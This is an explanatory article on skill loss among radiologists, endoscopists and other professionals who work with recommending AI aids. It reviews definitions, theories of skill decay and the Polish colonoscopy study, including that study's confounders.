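# Skill loss among clinicians and analysts who work with recommending AI aids

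## What is deskilling, and what makes an aid a recommending one?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. In writing on artificial intelligence, the word usually describes what happens to professionals, such as doctors, pilots or intelligence analysts, who work for a long time with software that supplies part or all of an answer, and who then do the work worse without it than if they had never used it. Their employers generally count on them to take over when the software stops or goes wrong, so the loss can go unnoticed until then.

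Suppose a radiologist in an emergency department has spent eight months reading wrist X-rays with a program that shows its finding before she looks at the image, such as whether the scaphoid (a small bone near the base of the thumb) is fractured. She checks the image, usually agrees, occasionally corrects the program, and signs. Then the program goes down, and she has to read forty X-rays alone. Deskilling concerns how well she reads them compared with how well she would have read them if the hospital had never bought the program.

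### Measuring a loss against what did not happen

Nobody can observe that second reading. The tempting substitute is to compare her unaided work before the program came with her unaided work afterwards, but eight months change other things too. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, list some of them: people gain experience, the mix of patients shifts, and a shortage of resources can push decisions one way or the other. They define a quantity that leaves such drift out, the skilling effect:

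λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)) ]

Here i indexes the N people in the study, and t is the time of the test. The row of ones and zeros is a person's history with the aid, with 1 for a decision made with it and 0 for a decision made without it. D is the decision the person would make after that history, and Y is the outcome of that decision, which in the simplest case is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term describes a person who had the aid for every decision before t but not at t, and the second describes the same person if they never had it. Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative λ as a sign of deskilling and a positive λ as a sign of "upskilling", an improvement that remains after the aid is removed.

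In an invented example, a group of radiologists finds 80 of every 100 fractures unaided in January, works with the program until the end of August, and finds 74 of every 100 in an unaided test in September. A second group, which never had the program, also starts at 80 but finds 76 in September because that month's patients had subtler fractures. The subtler fractures therefore account for 4 points of the first group's 6-point fall, and the skilling effect is 74 − 76 = −2 points.

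The drift can also be upward, which can hide a loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, participants who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first unaided phase and the last. An AI user whose score stayed the same would therefore have fallen behind them. In the last phase, when nobody had AI, participants who had earlier asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI help on skill. Scores from the phase with AI also overestimated, on average, how well the same users then did alone.

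When the baseline is rising, a negative λ also does not show that an expert has lost skill. λ is negative both for an expert who got worse and for one whose skill stayed the same while comparable colleagues improved. To tell the two apart, researchers need a test from before the aid arrived as well as a control group.

Few trials can estimate λ, because researchers have to withdraw the aid from some people after a period of use and compare them with others who have not yet had it. In the most common design, one group always has the aid and the other never does, so nobody loses it. Another design switches the aid on and off at random from case to case, so nobody's unaided work stays free of earlier exposure. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some participants always have the aid, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. They also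 reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In only 51 did the researchers examine how the effect changes with repeated exposure or persists after the aid is removed. An AI tool did the searching and screening for the review, and one person checked the data and corrected 36 entries on this point, so the count may not be exact, but there seems little doubt that such trials are scarce.

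Their definitions formally cover only aids that give a single recommended decision and stay fixed during the trial, which excludes large language models. The comparison still works reasonably well for these models. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with language-model assistants, also compared people's later unaided scores with those of a control group that had no AI.

### Neighbouring terms

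In an older sense, described by the labour theorist Harry Braverman in 1974, deskilling happens to a job when employers break it into standard pieces that need less expertise. The job can lose much of its skilled content while the people in it keep their skills, at least for a time. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) connects the medical usage with Braverman's and lists several synonyms for a person's loss of skill, including skill decay, skill fade and skill erosion. From here on, deskilling means this loss in the person.

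A trainee who has never read wrist X-rays without the program cannot lose the ability to do so. If the program did the work that would have taught her, her failure to learn is called never-skilling. In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin and Topol (2025) list never-skilling alongside deskilling and mis-skilling, in which a clinician adopts the AI's errors or biases. Natali and colleagues call the missed learning "upskilling inhibition". Their term covers advanced skills as well as basic ones, so it would also fit the expert who did not improve while her colleagues did.

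Mis-skilling differs from deskilling and never-skilling because the person has learned something, namely the program's errors. If the program regularly misses one kind of hairline fracture, a mis-skilled radiologist keeps missing it after the program is removed. A poor unaided score alone is not enough to tell the three apart. The person's starting level distinguishes never-skilling from deskilling, and the pattern of mistakes should help identify mis-skilling, since errors learned from the program should resemble its own.

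Automation bias differs from deskilling and occurs while the aid is on. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes its two usual forms. In an error of omission, a radiologist misses a fracture because the program didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she correctly sees that the bone is intact but defers to the program when it reports a fracture. Either error can happen on her first day with the program, while her skill is intact.

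Wang and Baiocchi use a toy model to separate over-reliance from skill loss exactly. In the model, people agree with the aid more often as exposure builds up, but their unaided decisions do not change, so λ is zero throughout. If the aid is right more often than not, this growing deference even raises average accuracy. With a two-way choice and an aid that is right 90% of the time, every ten extra points of blind agreement add eight points of accuracy (the factor is 2 × 0.9 − 1). Because the model assumes that λ is zero, it is not evidence of what happens in hospitals. It does show that a study of people working with the aid on, however careful, cannot establish whether they have lost skill. The medical literature often conflates over-reliance with deskilling. Natali and colleagues found that some papers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others treat it as a consequence.

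### Who produces the first solution

AI aids differ in how much of the work they leave to the user. For questions of skill, the most useful distinction is whether the user or the aid produces the first solution. One example is reading an X-ray of a patient who fell on an outstretched hand.

A *recommending* aid produces the first solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. For example, when a radiologist opens an image, the software already shows "scaphoid fracture, 91%". A ranked list of possible diagnoses or military targets also counts as a recommendation, because the user starts from the software's candidates.

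With a *cueing* aid, she sees a box around part of the bone but no diagnosis. She has to decide whether the faint line inside the box is a fracture, a normal marking or nothing. The software has done part of the search, but she still has to come up with the first solution herself.

A *critiquing* aid shows nothing until the clinician has written her report. If she writes "no fracture", it displays a comment that the notes record tenderness at the base of the thumb and that nobody took the extra view that shows the scaphoid best. She can then change her report or leave it.

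The distinction between recommending and critiquing is older than current AI. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, based it on what the user gives the program. An expert system, the recommending aid of its day, takes a description of the problem and produces a solution, while a critiquing system also takes the user's own solution and produces a critique. Irandoust objected to expert systems partly because users must accept or reject a solution that they had no part in working out and may not fully understand. Experiments are needed to show whether critiquing also does more for the user's skill, and the few that exist are discussed later.

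Some critiquing systems are close to being recommending aids. Irandoust separates analytical critics, which check the user's work against rules and constraints, from comparative critics, which generate a complete solution and report where the user's differs. JANUS, a program for kitchen design, was analytical and looked for bad spatial arrangements. ATTENDING, for anaesthesia, was comparative. Irandoust notes that a comparative critic can nudge users towards making their work more like the system's. If it also displays its own solution, it is a recommending aid, but one that gives its recommendation only after the user has produced something. The order of events is therefore a better test than whether the software contains an answer.

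*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the Polish colonoscopy study as the most discussed field evidence of deskilling. That study concerns a cueing aid. Computer-aided detection (CADe) for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, draws a box around suspected polyps on the live image. The endoscopist still steers the camera, judges what is in the box and decides whether to remove it. The study is therefore evidence about help with visual search, and it bears on recommending aids only by inference.

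A recommending aid takes over more of the work than one that only draws a box on a screen, which suggests a larger loss of skill. But someone who reviews a proposed diagnosis still has to weigh findings against it, and that might keep some of the reasoning in use. The tasks also differ. Greengrass's framework for diagnostic reasoning excludes procedural skills and purely perceptual tasks on the ground that they involve different mechanisms and outcomes. A decline in spotting polyps is therefore a reason to look for a decline in diagnosis or in target development (the staff work of finding, identifying and documenting a possible military target), but it is weak evidence that one exists.

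### Producing an answer and judging one

Working with a recommending aid could affect two of the radiologist's abilities. *Generative skill* is the ability to produce a sound solution from raw material, here an unmarked X-ray. *Evaluative skill* is the ability to judge whether a solution proposed by someone or something else is sound. Evaluative skill can exist without generative skill. Irandoust observes that a film critic need not know how to make a film, and a spelling checker finds mistakes in sentences that it could not have written.

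People who work with a recommending aid for months get plenty of practice in judging answers but little in producing them. Natali and colleagues describe the change in medicine as a move from diagnosing patients to validating what the AI proposes. Some authors see this partly as progress. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "restructuring" for a shift in a physician's core competence from memorised knowledge to critical validation. It lists this separately from deskilling, which it describes as a decline in independent reasoning and hypothesis generation. In an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), a physician named Ganjoo expects that knowing the most facts will matter less than being able to challenge and override an AI's output. If that is right, losing skill at producing answers might be acceptable, but only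 if people can still judge answers well once they have stopped producing them. None of these authors has shown that they can.

Generative and evaluative skill also need different tests. A researcher can measure generative skill by switching the aid off and giving the radiologist an unmarked X-ray, which is the kind of test the skilling effect most naturally describes. To measure evaluative skill, the researcher must supply finished answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the radiologist catches. A low count could mean that she can't see the errors, or that she has stopped looking for them because the program is usually right, which is automation bias.

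How much each skill matters depends on how the aid fails. In an outage there is no answer to judge, so only generative skill helps. But everyone knows the aid is off, so a hospital can call in more staff or slow down.

Unfamiliar cases are harder to notice. Irandoust warned that a shift in the problem domain can make an expert system inoperative, and a program trained on adult wrists may be of little use on a child's. Sometimes the program gives no answer, but sometimes it gives a poor one in the usual format, and the user then has to recognise that the program can't handle the case before she can start on it herself.

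An aid can also confidently give a wrong answer on a case that looks ordinary, with nothing on the screen to reveal the mistake. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students saw misleading AI-generated explanations. Their diagnostic accuracy fell below that of a baseline without explanations, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. This suggests that users may get little warning of such errors, but the experiment tested students while they were seeing bad advice, so it does not establish that they had lost any skill afterwards. A radiologist facing such an error needs evaluative skill to reject the answer and generative skill to replace it, even when the program seems to be working normally.

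## Why would checking an aid's answers weaken the ability to produce one's own?

A radiologist who checks a program's findings still looks at wrist X-rays all day, so it isn't obvious why she should get worse at reading them. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Her skill may fade because she no longer uses it, she may remember less from answers she reads than from answers she works out, she may get into the habit of searching less thoroughly, or the few cases she still reads alone may be the wrong ones to learn from. She may also fail to notice any of this. These could all be true at once, but they imply different things about how quickly she would lose skill and how easily she could regain it.

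### The argument from industrial automation

Much of the reasoning predates current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic controllers ran the process and a human operator stood by. She argued that designers see operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

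Taking over from an automated system requires skills that depend on practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Working out what has gone wrong also depends on practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing whether it worked.

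Operators take over when something is already wrong and the usual actions may not help, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less of it. They also lack a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

Monitoring does not make up for the missing practice. After about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. And if the computer decides faster and uses more information than operators can, they can't check its reasoning as it runs and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training, because their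 operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms would provide.

She also considered computers that give advice, which are closer to a recommending aid. An operator who follows advice responds more slowly and less fluently than one who generates actions himself and, in her words, gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

Scattered studies support this argument, but parts of it fit a radiologist poorly. An X-ray doesn't change while she thinks about it, so she loses little by seeing it for the first time. She also examines every image, whereas a plant operator may have nothing to do for hours. The important question is whether examining an image with the aid's answer beside it counts as practice.

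### Skill loss through disuse

If checking an aid's answers doesn't count as practice, research on people who stop practising altogether gives some idea of what to expect. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined studies that tested people right after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed the change as *d*, the later average score minus the earlier one, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people), so a negative *d* is a loss. After removing outliers, they had 178 data points.

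| Time without practice | Data points | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.27 means that the average person after more than a year does worse than about 90% of people did right after training. (The abstract gives −1.4 for this interval, but the results table has −1.27.) The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily with time, probably because the results for each interval come from different studies with different tasks. About half the data points come from gaps of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratory studies.

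The early losses also seem to depend heavily on the kind of skill. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis for skills with a physical component, using only studies published by 1998. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations over gaps of up to a week, compared with the 1.01 that Arthur and colleagues found across all their tasks. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), adds newer studies and estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that rate, people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months without practice. Losing half the gain in speed takes about 13 months.

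Reading X-rays is mostly mental work, and Arthur and colleagues found more loss on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). Part of this gap may come from how researchers scored the tasks, because loss was much greater on measures of accuracy (−1.00) than on measures of speed (−0.32), and accuracy was the measure for 95 of the 109 cognitive data points but only 50 of the 69 physical ones. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the scoring could explain about a quarter of the gap. The analysis did not focus on perceptual skills, such as telling a hairline fracture from a normal marking.

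Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, extend the idea of disuse to people who never stop working. Someone can keep doing a task but no longer do parts of it. Airline pilots' hand-flying, for example, held up better than their ability to keep track of the flight. AI assistants take over more of the thinking than an autopilot does, and thinking skills fade faster than manual ones, so they expect AI to cause greater skill loss than older automation did. Their paper is theoretical, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill.

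Their prediction is reasonable, but the decay figures probably overstate the danger for an experienced radiologist. She has years of practice, while many people in those studies had just learned the task, sometimes only to the point of one error-free attempt. Earlier reviews treated practice beyond first mastery as the best protection against decay, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data to confirm it. She may also read some X-rays without the aid, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had even occasional chances to perform the skill, such as an earlier test or access to a simulator.

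### Reading answers and producing them

Other research compares people who read an answer with people who produce it. In experiments on the *generation effect*, which Slamecka and Graf described in 1978, some participants read a word such as "friend" and others produce it from a fragment or from a cue such as "enemy". Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) explain that people who generated the words often remember them better in a later test. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 86 such studies and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) cite experiments that found the effect with trivia questions and mathematical problems too.

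A radiologist who opens an image and sees the aid's answer, "scaphoid fracture, 91%", is in roughly the same position as the participants who read the word instead of producing it. She will probably remember less about the case than if she had found the fracture herself.

But checking an answer takes more thought than reading a word, and in this respect it resembles a recognition test, where people decide whether an answer in front of them is right. According to *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), a meta-analysis, recall tests improve later memory more than recognition tests do, and its results support the view that effort is part of the reason. Checking may therefore preserve some of the ability to produce answers, but less than producing them would.

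All this evidence concerns memory for particular items, such as whether someone remembers the word "friend" ten minutes or a week later. But to read a new X-ray, a clinician must apply what she learned from earlier ones to an image she has never seen. The generation effect also varies a good deal between experiments, and psychologists still disagree about its cause. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues assessed seven theories of it in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*.

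The effect better explains why an experienced radiologist might fail to learn something new than why she might lose a skill she already has. She learns little from her ten-thousandth ordinary fracture, whether she or the program finds it. She would miss a bigger chance to learn if the program found a kind of fracture she had never seen, and a trainee would miss that chance in nearly every case.

### Withheld effort

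She could also do worse without having lost any ability. Suppose she used to inspect every bone in the wrist in a fixed order. After a few months with the program, she looks mainly at the places where it usually reports a finding. When the program goes down, she keeps to the shorter routine out of habit and misses a fracture she would have recognised at once if she had looked there.

The skilling effect λ can't distinguish a bad habit, such as not searching the whole image, from lost ability, because it would be negative either way. The difference doesn't matter to a patient with a missed fracture, but it matters to the hospital because a reminder might fix a bad habit within a day, whereas lost ability calls for retraining.

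Macnamara and colleagues expect automation bias and complacency to end when the automation is removed. This seems too simple, since a habit of looking less could persist for a while afterward. They cite research in which automated information changed where people looked and made them cross-check less often, and researchers have used eye-tracking to study the same question in colonoscopy.

Older evidence suggests that people adjust their effort to the situation. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko on people who shared a task with a computer. They let the computer do most of the work when there was little to do, and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. They could evidently do the work in both conditions and chose when to do it.

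A change of pace can also look like skill loss. People who work faster usually make more mistakes, and Tatel warns that researchers may misread a new balance between speed and accuracy as a decline in skill. In the studies that measured both, changes in speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.16). A study of radiologists should therefore record both how long they spend on each image and how many fractures they find.

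It is hard to say how much of the effect of AI found so far comes from people withholding effort. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that early AI studies found short-term differences and associations but did not establish a decline that persists after the assistance stops.

### The cases that remain

Unaided practice falls faster than you might expect from a program's share of the work. Suppose a radiologist reads 400 wrist X-rays a month, 360 of them routine and 40 hard. She only checks the program's answer on the X-rays it handles, and she reads the rest unaided. The program might handle a random selection, or it might take the routine X-rays first and leave her the hard ones.

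| Share the program handles | X-rays she reads unaided each month | If the selection is random | If it takes routine X-rays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 360 routine, 40 hard | 360 routine, 40 hard |
| 50% | 200 | 180 routine, 20 hard | 160 routine, 40 hard |
| 90% | 40 | 36 routine, 4 hard | 40 hard |
| 99% | 4 | Nearly all routine, with a hard one every two or three months | 4 hard |

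Going from 90% to 99% takes only 36 more X-rays a month off her list, but it removes nine-tenths of her remaining practice. She gets almost no unaided practice with uncommon injuries. If one X-ray in 100 shows a particular kind of fracture, she would normally see four a month. If the program handles a random 99% of X-rays, she would read one of these fractures unaided about every two years. Many recommending aids answer every case, which leaves her with no unaided practice until an outage.

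The last column is closest to the situation that worried Bainbridge. She argued that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts. The radiologist may recognise a faint fracture partly because she has seen thousands of ordinary wrists and knows what normal variation looks like. If hard cases are the only ones she reads on her own, she may slowly lose that standard of comparison.

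This is plausible, but Bainbridge offers no experiment that isolates the effect, and the table suggests a reason to doubt it. When the program takes 90% of the work, all of it routine, the radiologist still reads all 40 hard X-rays herself and has more time for each, so she could even get better at them. She also still sees the ordinary wrists when she checks the program's answers, though nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain her sense of what is normal.

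Long experience won't protect all of a clinician's skills equally. Greengrass notes that a clinician can be an expert in general and still have a weak mental picture of a particular condition, or none. A radiologist who has read adult wrists for 20 years may have seen few children's wrists. If a program handles most of those cases, she could end up with hardly any skill in an area where she had little to begin with.

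### Why users might not notice

Macnamara and colleagues argue that a radiologist who works with AI may well not know that her unaided reading is getting worse. If she knew, she could ask for practice, or slow down when the program is off. Someone who has given up a task altogether expects to be rusty, but a person who works with AI is still doing the job and getting good results, which are weak evidence of how she would manage alone. Macnamara and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who believes his skills are sharp because his operations keep succeeding, and who doesn't ask whether he could still choose the right technique or find his way through complicated anatomy without the assistant.

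Learners may misjudge themselves in other ways. Macnamara and colleagues borrow three illusions from Messeri and Crockett: people may think that they understand something more deeply than they do, that they have considered all the possibilities rather than only those the AI offered, or that the AI is unbiased. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" for a similar pattern, in which learners produce work far above their own level with AI but learn little.

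Poor self-knowledge would allow a loss of skill to continue, though it would not cause the initial loss. Researchers could easily test for it by asking radiologists to predict their unaided scores before switching the program off. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, radiologists who have used the program for months should overestimate themselves by more than those who never had it.

### Telling the explanations apart

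The other explanations predict different things about when the loss would appear, what would reverse it, and which parts of the work would suffer.

| Explanation | When the loss appears | What reverses it | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Gradually, as time without practice adds up | Practice | The steps the program has taken over |
| Reading instead of producing | With each new kind of case that she only checks | Working out such cases herself | Material she first met after the program arrived |
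| Withheld effort | Within days, once she trusts the program | A decision to look harder | Searching and double-checking |
| Skewed practice | Gradually, as her unaided cases become fewer or less varied | Practice on the missing kinds of case | The kinds of case she no longer reads alone |

People relearn old skills quickly, so a rapid recovery doesn't prove that the problem was only withheld effort. Tatel describes an experiment from 1906 in which a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. He and others who tested themselves this way had lost some skill, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it. A radiologist who is back to normal after a week without the program may likewise have relearned a skill she had lost.

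A better test is to see whether she improves before she has had a chance to relearn. On her first morning without the program, researchers could ask her to read a set of X-rays twice. For the second reading, they would give her unlimited time, remind her to search the whole image and pay her a small amount for each fracture she correctly finds. They would not tell her which answers were right. Colleagues who had never used the program would do the same, since anyone might find more on a second look. If she catches up with them on the second reading, she still had the ability and wasn't using it. If she still misses fractures that they find, more effort is not enough to close the gap.

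The effect of checking an aid's answers could depend on how long a clinician has worked with the aid. A clinician who stops searching the whole image also stops practising that search, so what is only a habit after three weeks could become a loss of ability after three years.

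## Did endoscopists find fewer adenomas unaided after working with AI?

Nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed shortly before their centres introduced polyp-detection software, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it shortly afterwards. It is much less certain that the software caused the fall, because the mix of patients changed at about the same time and researchers in Norway and Japan found no comparable decline.

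An adenoma is a growth in the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with a higher ADR are less likely to get bowel cancer later, so hospitals use ADR to judge endoscopists' work. But ADR also depends on the patients. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. A falling ADR can therefore mean that endoscopists are missing more adenomas, or that fewer of their patients have them.

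### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four centres taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. The centres introduced CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Endoscopists alternated between days when the software came on automatically and days when it stayed off.

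Budzyń and colleagues studied diagnostic colonoscopies, such as those for a change in bowel habits, and excluded screening patients. They compared 795 unaided procedures from roughly the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction to give people time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

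The study's headline result compares unaided procedures in the autumn with unaided procedures in the winter, and that comparison was not randomised. The random assignment mentioned in the abstract applied only once the software was in place, when the date decided whether a patient had an aided or an unaided examination. No group of endoscopists went without the software throughout. The study therefore can't separate the effect of working with AI on endoscopists' skill from anything else that changed between the two periods.

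| Unaided colonoscopies | Before CADe (795) | After CADe (648) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma (ADR) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 0.0089 |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.071 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Colorectal cancers | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) | 0.35 |

ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patient's sex, age group and reason for referral, and estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53–0.89).

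None of the other measures fell significantly, which seems to weaken this result. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the drop in ADR. This decrease wasn't statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones most likely to become cancer, didn't fall, which is a better reason for doubt. But the endoscopists found only about 90 of them in the two periods combined, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half, so we can't tell from these data whether the endoscopists missed anything dangerous.

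### Different centres and different patients

The fall was very uneven. Subtracting the "before" counts from the totals for each centre gives the following rates.

| Centre | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% (79/199) | 27.6% (53/192) | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% (58/197) | 21.0% (33/157) | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46/201) | 19.0% (36/189) | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43/198) | 20.9% (23/110) | −0.8 |

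Budzyń and colleagues note that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean. A centre that had an unusually good autumn by luck would probably have had a more ordinary winter with or without AI. This could explain why the centres that started highest fell most, but it explains the overall decline less well, because centres with an unlucky autumn should then have improved, and neither Centre 2 nor Centre 4 did.

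The fall was also concentrated in five of the nineteen endoscopists, who by a rough count account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. These five were the women in the group, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. With so few people, the difference probably has more to do with the individuals and their patients than with their sex.

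A bigger problem is that the patients may have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis, aided and unaided together, rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent complaints and fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

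Adjustment only partly accounts for differences between the patients in the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the adenoma detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they split age into only two groups, at 60, so a patient of 61 counted the same as one of 85. They also didn't know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

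The extra appointments may also have made the endoscopists hurry, in which case they would have found fewer adenomas. Their total workload needn't have grown, though, since diagnostic patients were taking the place of screening patients. Researchers usually check for hurrying with the withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, but the Polish records didn't include it.

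### The aided rate was low as well

On days when the software was on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies, or 25.3%. This was higher than their unaided ADR in the same months but lower than their 28.4% before they had the software.

If the endoscopists had only become worse at working without the software, their aided ADR should have been at least the old baseline of 28.4%. It should have been higher, because an earlier randomised trial of the same product found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised 28.4% to 34%. Instead, it was below 28.4%. The shortfall could be chance, since the odds ratio comparing aided work with the old baseline was 0.80 (0.63–1.02), but it makes a change in the patients more plausible.

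If the winter patients had fewer adenomas, that could explain the whole decline in unaided ADR even if nobody's skill changed. If the software raises ADR by a fifth, an aided ADR of 25.3% implies that the same endoscopists would find adenomas in about 21% of these patients unaided. They actually found them in 22.4%. The one-fifth figure comes from other endoscopists and patients, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

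Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that exposure to AI lowered the endoscopists' unaided ADR. They suggest that something similar may have happened in the randomised trials that made CADe look useful. If endoscopists' unaided work had already deteriorated in those trials, the software would have seemed more effective than it was. If they are right, the software in Poland restored about half of a loss that it had caused.

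If this is right, the deterioration must also have affected aided work. It could have, because CADe can only draw a box around what the camera shows. An endoscopist who has started to look less carefully behind folds in the bowel will miss adenomas there whether or not the software is on.

The software may also have helped less than usual. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a Montreal study, compared procedures early and late in the endoscopist's day. Aided ADR dropped from 49.9% in the first three procedures to 39.9% in later ones, while unaided ADR stayed around 40%. If tired endoscopists pay less attention to the software's alert boxes, long patient lists could have kept aided ADR down in Poland.

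### Lost ability or less careful searching?

If the software did cause some of the decline, it did so quickly. These endoscopists had decades of practice, and after the software arrived they still performed nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without it, so they had hardly stopped practising unaided. A change in effort or habit on the unaided days seems a more likely explanation than a lost ability to recognise adenomas.

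Budzyń and colleagues also favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that people come to over-rely on such systems and then become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without them. The endoscopists always knew whether the software was on, so they could have treated unaided examinations as inferior, but nobody measured their motivation.

Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, wrote an editorial accompanying the study. According to a news report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, he proposed weaker visual search habits, altered gaze, duller pattern recognition and lower confidence as possible causes, and recommended regular sessions without AI. In Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, he said the findings "temper the current enthusiasm for rapid adoption" of AI tools.

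The evidence on gaze comes from *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which 21 people with varying experience watched 29 colonoscopy videos, once with CADe and once without, while their eyes were tracked. With CADe, their eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image, and they more often mistook normal lining for a polyp. They reacted to polyps no faster, although the software detected polyps sooner than they did. Troya and colleagues name deskilling as a possible consequence.

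The viewers' eyes moved less while the software was on, as you would expect if they were waiting for a box to appear instead of searching for themselves. The experiment did not test whether they kept searching less after a period of regular use. They also watched videos that someone else had filmed, so it could not test whether they would neglect to look behind folds.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) think that a change in where endoscopists direct their attention needn't be harmful. They call it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. With software detecting polyps, an endoscopist might spend less effort checking every frame and more exposing the whole lining or working out which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals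 fail to preserve the skills endoscopists need when the software is absent or wrong.

If the Polish endoscopists did reallocate their effort in this way, it had no visible benefit. Better exposure of the lining should have raised their aided ADR, but that rate stayed below the old baseline. The study didn't directly measure how much of the lining they inspected, so the question remains open.

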